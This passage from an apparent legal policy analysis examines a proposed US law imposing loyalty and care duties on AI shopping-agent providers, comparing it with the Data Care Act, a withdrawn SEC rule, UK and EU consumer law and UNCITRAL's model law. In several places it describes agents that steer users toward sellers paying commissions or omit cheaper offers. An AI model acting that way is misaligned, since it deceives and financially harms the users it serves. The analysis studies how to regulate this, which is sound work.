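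These are good reasons to doubt that the FTC could judge every choice an agent makes, but they cast less doubt on its ability to police commissions, which show up in a company's accounts. That is another reason to add an express rule on commissions instead of relying on the general ban. For the jacket, a tester could remove all information about who owned each brand and see whether the agent's choices changed.

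Goodman thinks governments can address the lack of technology by supporting research into auditing and setting standards that push companies to improve. She cites older American rules that opened telephone networks to other companies' equipment and let customers keep their numbers when they changed providers. But she warns that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar rules against Apple and Meta.

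Her political objection is harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. An FTC that depended on the president's approval would decide which agents could register, which certifiers to recognise and which companies to punish. A provider might reasonably fear losing its registration because its owner had criticised the president, and users might reasonably fear that a company on good terms with the White House would escape punishment. Letting state attorneys general and users sue would reduce the second danger, but the FTC would still control registration.

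Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises technology companies, warns that the bill's limits on data use could strain companies that depend on targeted advertising and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. It adds that loyal agents might ignore advertisements and avoid impulse purchases, so sellers would try to influence the software instead. The shift away from targeted advertising is largely what the bill is meant to achieve for users. But sellers' attempts to influence agents could leave users worse off if agents proved easy to manipulate, and the bill doesn't distinguish between advertising to an agent and tricking it.

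The firm also notes that forcing platforms to admit outside agents could give attackers more ways in. The draft partly addresses this by letting platforms set security standards and reject agents that don't meet them. Platforms could also use those standards as an excuse to keep out competitors, so much would depend on how quickly the FTC decided appeals.

In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar revived a related proposal to stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that earlier versions died amid strong opposition from technology companies. Warner's rules on platform access would probably meet the same resistance, which could also keep the duties to users from becoming law. Congress could pass the duties separately, since an agent can be loyal whether or not Amazon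 has to give it access.

### The bill's prospects

S. 5051 has little chance of becoming law in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it. Senate records from July list Warner as the only sponsor and show that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner's office published endorsements for several other bills in the July package but none for this one.

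Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, blocked a different AI bill in late September when Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. At the hearing on rogue agents the next day, most Republicans on the panel largely agreed with President Trump that regulation shouldn't slow the country in its competition with China.

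*S. 1634* (2025), the latest version of an earlier Warner bill, would let people appoint a trusted service to manage their social media accounts. Hawley joined Warner and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on the bill in May 2025, and it might do better with a Republican co-sponsor.

### Earlier American attempts

In 2018, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, sponsored the Data Care Act, which was based on Balkin's theory of information fiduciaries. It would have given online services duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality when handling their users' personal data. Schatz later reintroduced it, but it never passed.

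Its duty of loyalty was narrower than Warner's. A company would have broken it only if its use of personal data benefited the company to the user's detriment and also either caused foreseeable, material physical or financial harm or would have been "unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user. In Warner's draft, any one of detriment, foreseeable harm or breach of the user's expectations is enough.

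The Data Care Act probably would not have protected the user in Case A. The provider needed no personal data to prefer the $450 seller, and a court might not consider $25 a material loss. The result could change if the provider had searched users' shopping histories for people who rarely check prices and steered only them, because many people would find that highly offensive.

The Data Care Act better addressed Goodman's worry about the FTC because it would also have let states bring enforcement actions. A state attorney general could have acted against a company that the FTC chose not to pursue.

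In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed stricter rules for brokers and investment advisers, out of concern about software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. A trading app, for example, might learn which notifications make customers trade more often, which could earn the company money whether or not the customers profited. Firms would have had to look for such conflicts and, where the technology put their interests ahead of investors', eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it.

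This is close to the sequence that Lange proposes for AI companies. It suits software well because removing the firm's profit from a program's ranking of investments changes the ranking, which a notice about commissions doesn't do.

The proposal's weakness was that it covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method used to predict or direct investment behaviour, which critics said could include an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected that the SEC was abandoning its traditional reliance on disclosure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration, along with more than a dozen others. The older fiduciary duty that investment advisers owe their clients still protected customers of robo-advisers, but shoppers have no similar protection.

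### Britain and the European Union

British and EU regulators have mostly applied existing consumer law to AI agents. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. A business is responsible for what its agent does, much as it is for what its staff do, even if another company supplied the software. This is compatible with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because consumer law regulates the business's own dealings with its customers.

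The guidance fits a shop's refund chatbot most easily, but the ban on misleading omissions also applies to the provider of a personal shopping agent, because the provider is a business and its users are its customers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine businesses for such omissions without first going to court. British consumer law does not, however, contain a duty of loyalty.

The European Commission has been preparing a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation between July and October 2025 on problems such as manipulative website design, addictive features and personalised offers that exploit people's weaknesses. Its work programme scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to apply for some time. An agent that uses people's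 shopping histories to steer them would fit among the practices in the consultation, but a ban on manipulation would be less useful in Case A, where the agent simply didn't mention a cheaper offer.

The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and academics, has written principles and model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Under these, the assistant's contracts normally count as the consumer's own, and the consumer keeps the usual legal protections. A shop therefore couldn't refuse a refund on the grounds that software placed the order. The rules aren't binding unless a legislature adopts them, but they could influence the Digital Fairness Act and later laws.

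### Contracts made by software

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which writes model laws that countries can adopt, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It addresses one of the questions that Warner's bill leaves open. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because software formed it without a person reviewing the deal. Unless the two sides have agreed on another method of attribution, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them.

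As an exception, the other side can't rely on something the system did if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose a user asks for a good hotel in New York, and the agent books a room at its normal price of $900 a night. The user may be shocked, but the hotel has no reason to think anything has gone wrong, so the booking stands. If the agent instead misplaced a decimal point and offered $9,000 for the same room, the hotel should realise the mistake and couldn't hold the user to the price.

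This divides the risk sensibly between the user and the hotel, because the user chose to send the agent and the hotel should lose out only if it ignored an obvious error. It doesn't cover whether the provider must compensate the user for the $900 room. The Model Law also creates no duty of loyalty and leaves duties to disclose information to each country's other laws, so it would do little about a secret commission or a faulty gearbox.

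The table compares the main duties in these proposals and in the existing British and European rules.

| Law or proposal | Duty | Who bears it | Closest standard | Can the protected person waive it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Don't benefit at the user's expense; limit the use of data | Provider, through its agent | Fiduciary duty, without the option of consent | No | FTC |
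| AI AGENT Act | Take care, keep records and limit delegation | Provider, through its agent | Fiduciary duty of care, with specific rules | No, though users can authorise a particular delegation | FTC |
| AI AGENT Act | Give registered agents fair access | Large platforms | None of the three; a competition rule | Not stated | FTC |
| Data Care Act (not passed) | Don't use data to users' detriment in seriously harmful or offensive ways | Online services | Limited fiduciary duty | The duty of loyalty has no exception for consent | FTC and states |
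| SEC proposal of 2023 (withdrawn) | Eliminate or neutralise conflicts in software | Brokers and investment advisers | Stricter than ordinary fiduciary duty | No | SEC |
| British consumer law | Don't leave out information consumers need | Businesses | Good faith | No | Mainly the CMA |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Honest dealing | No | Mainly national authorities |
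| UNCITRAL Model Law | Stand by the agent's contracts, except for actions the other side should know were unexpected | User | Arm's-length dealing | The parties can agree on another way to attribute actions | Courts, in countries that adopt it |
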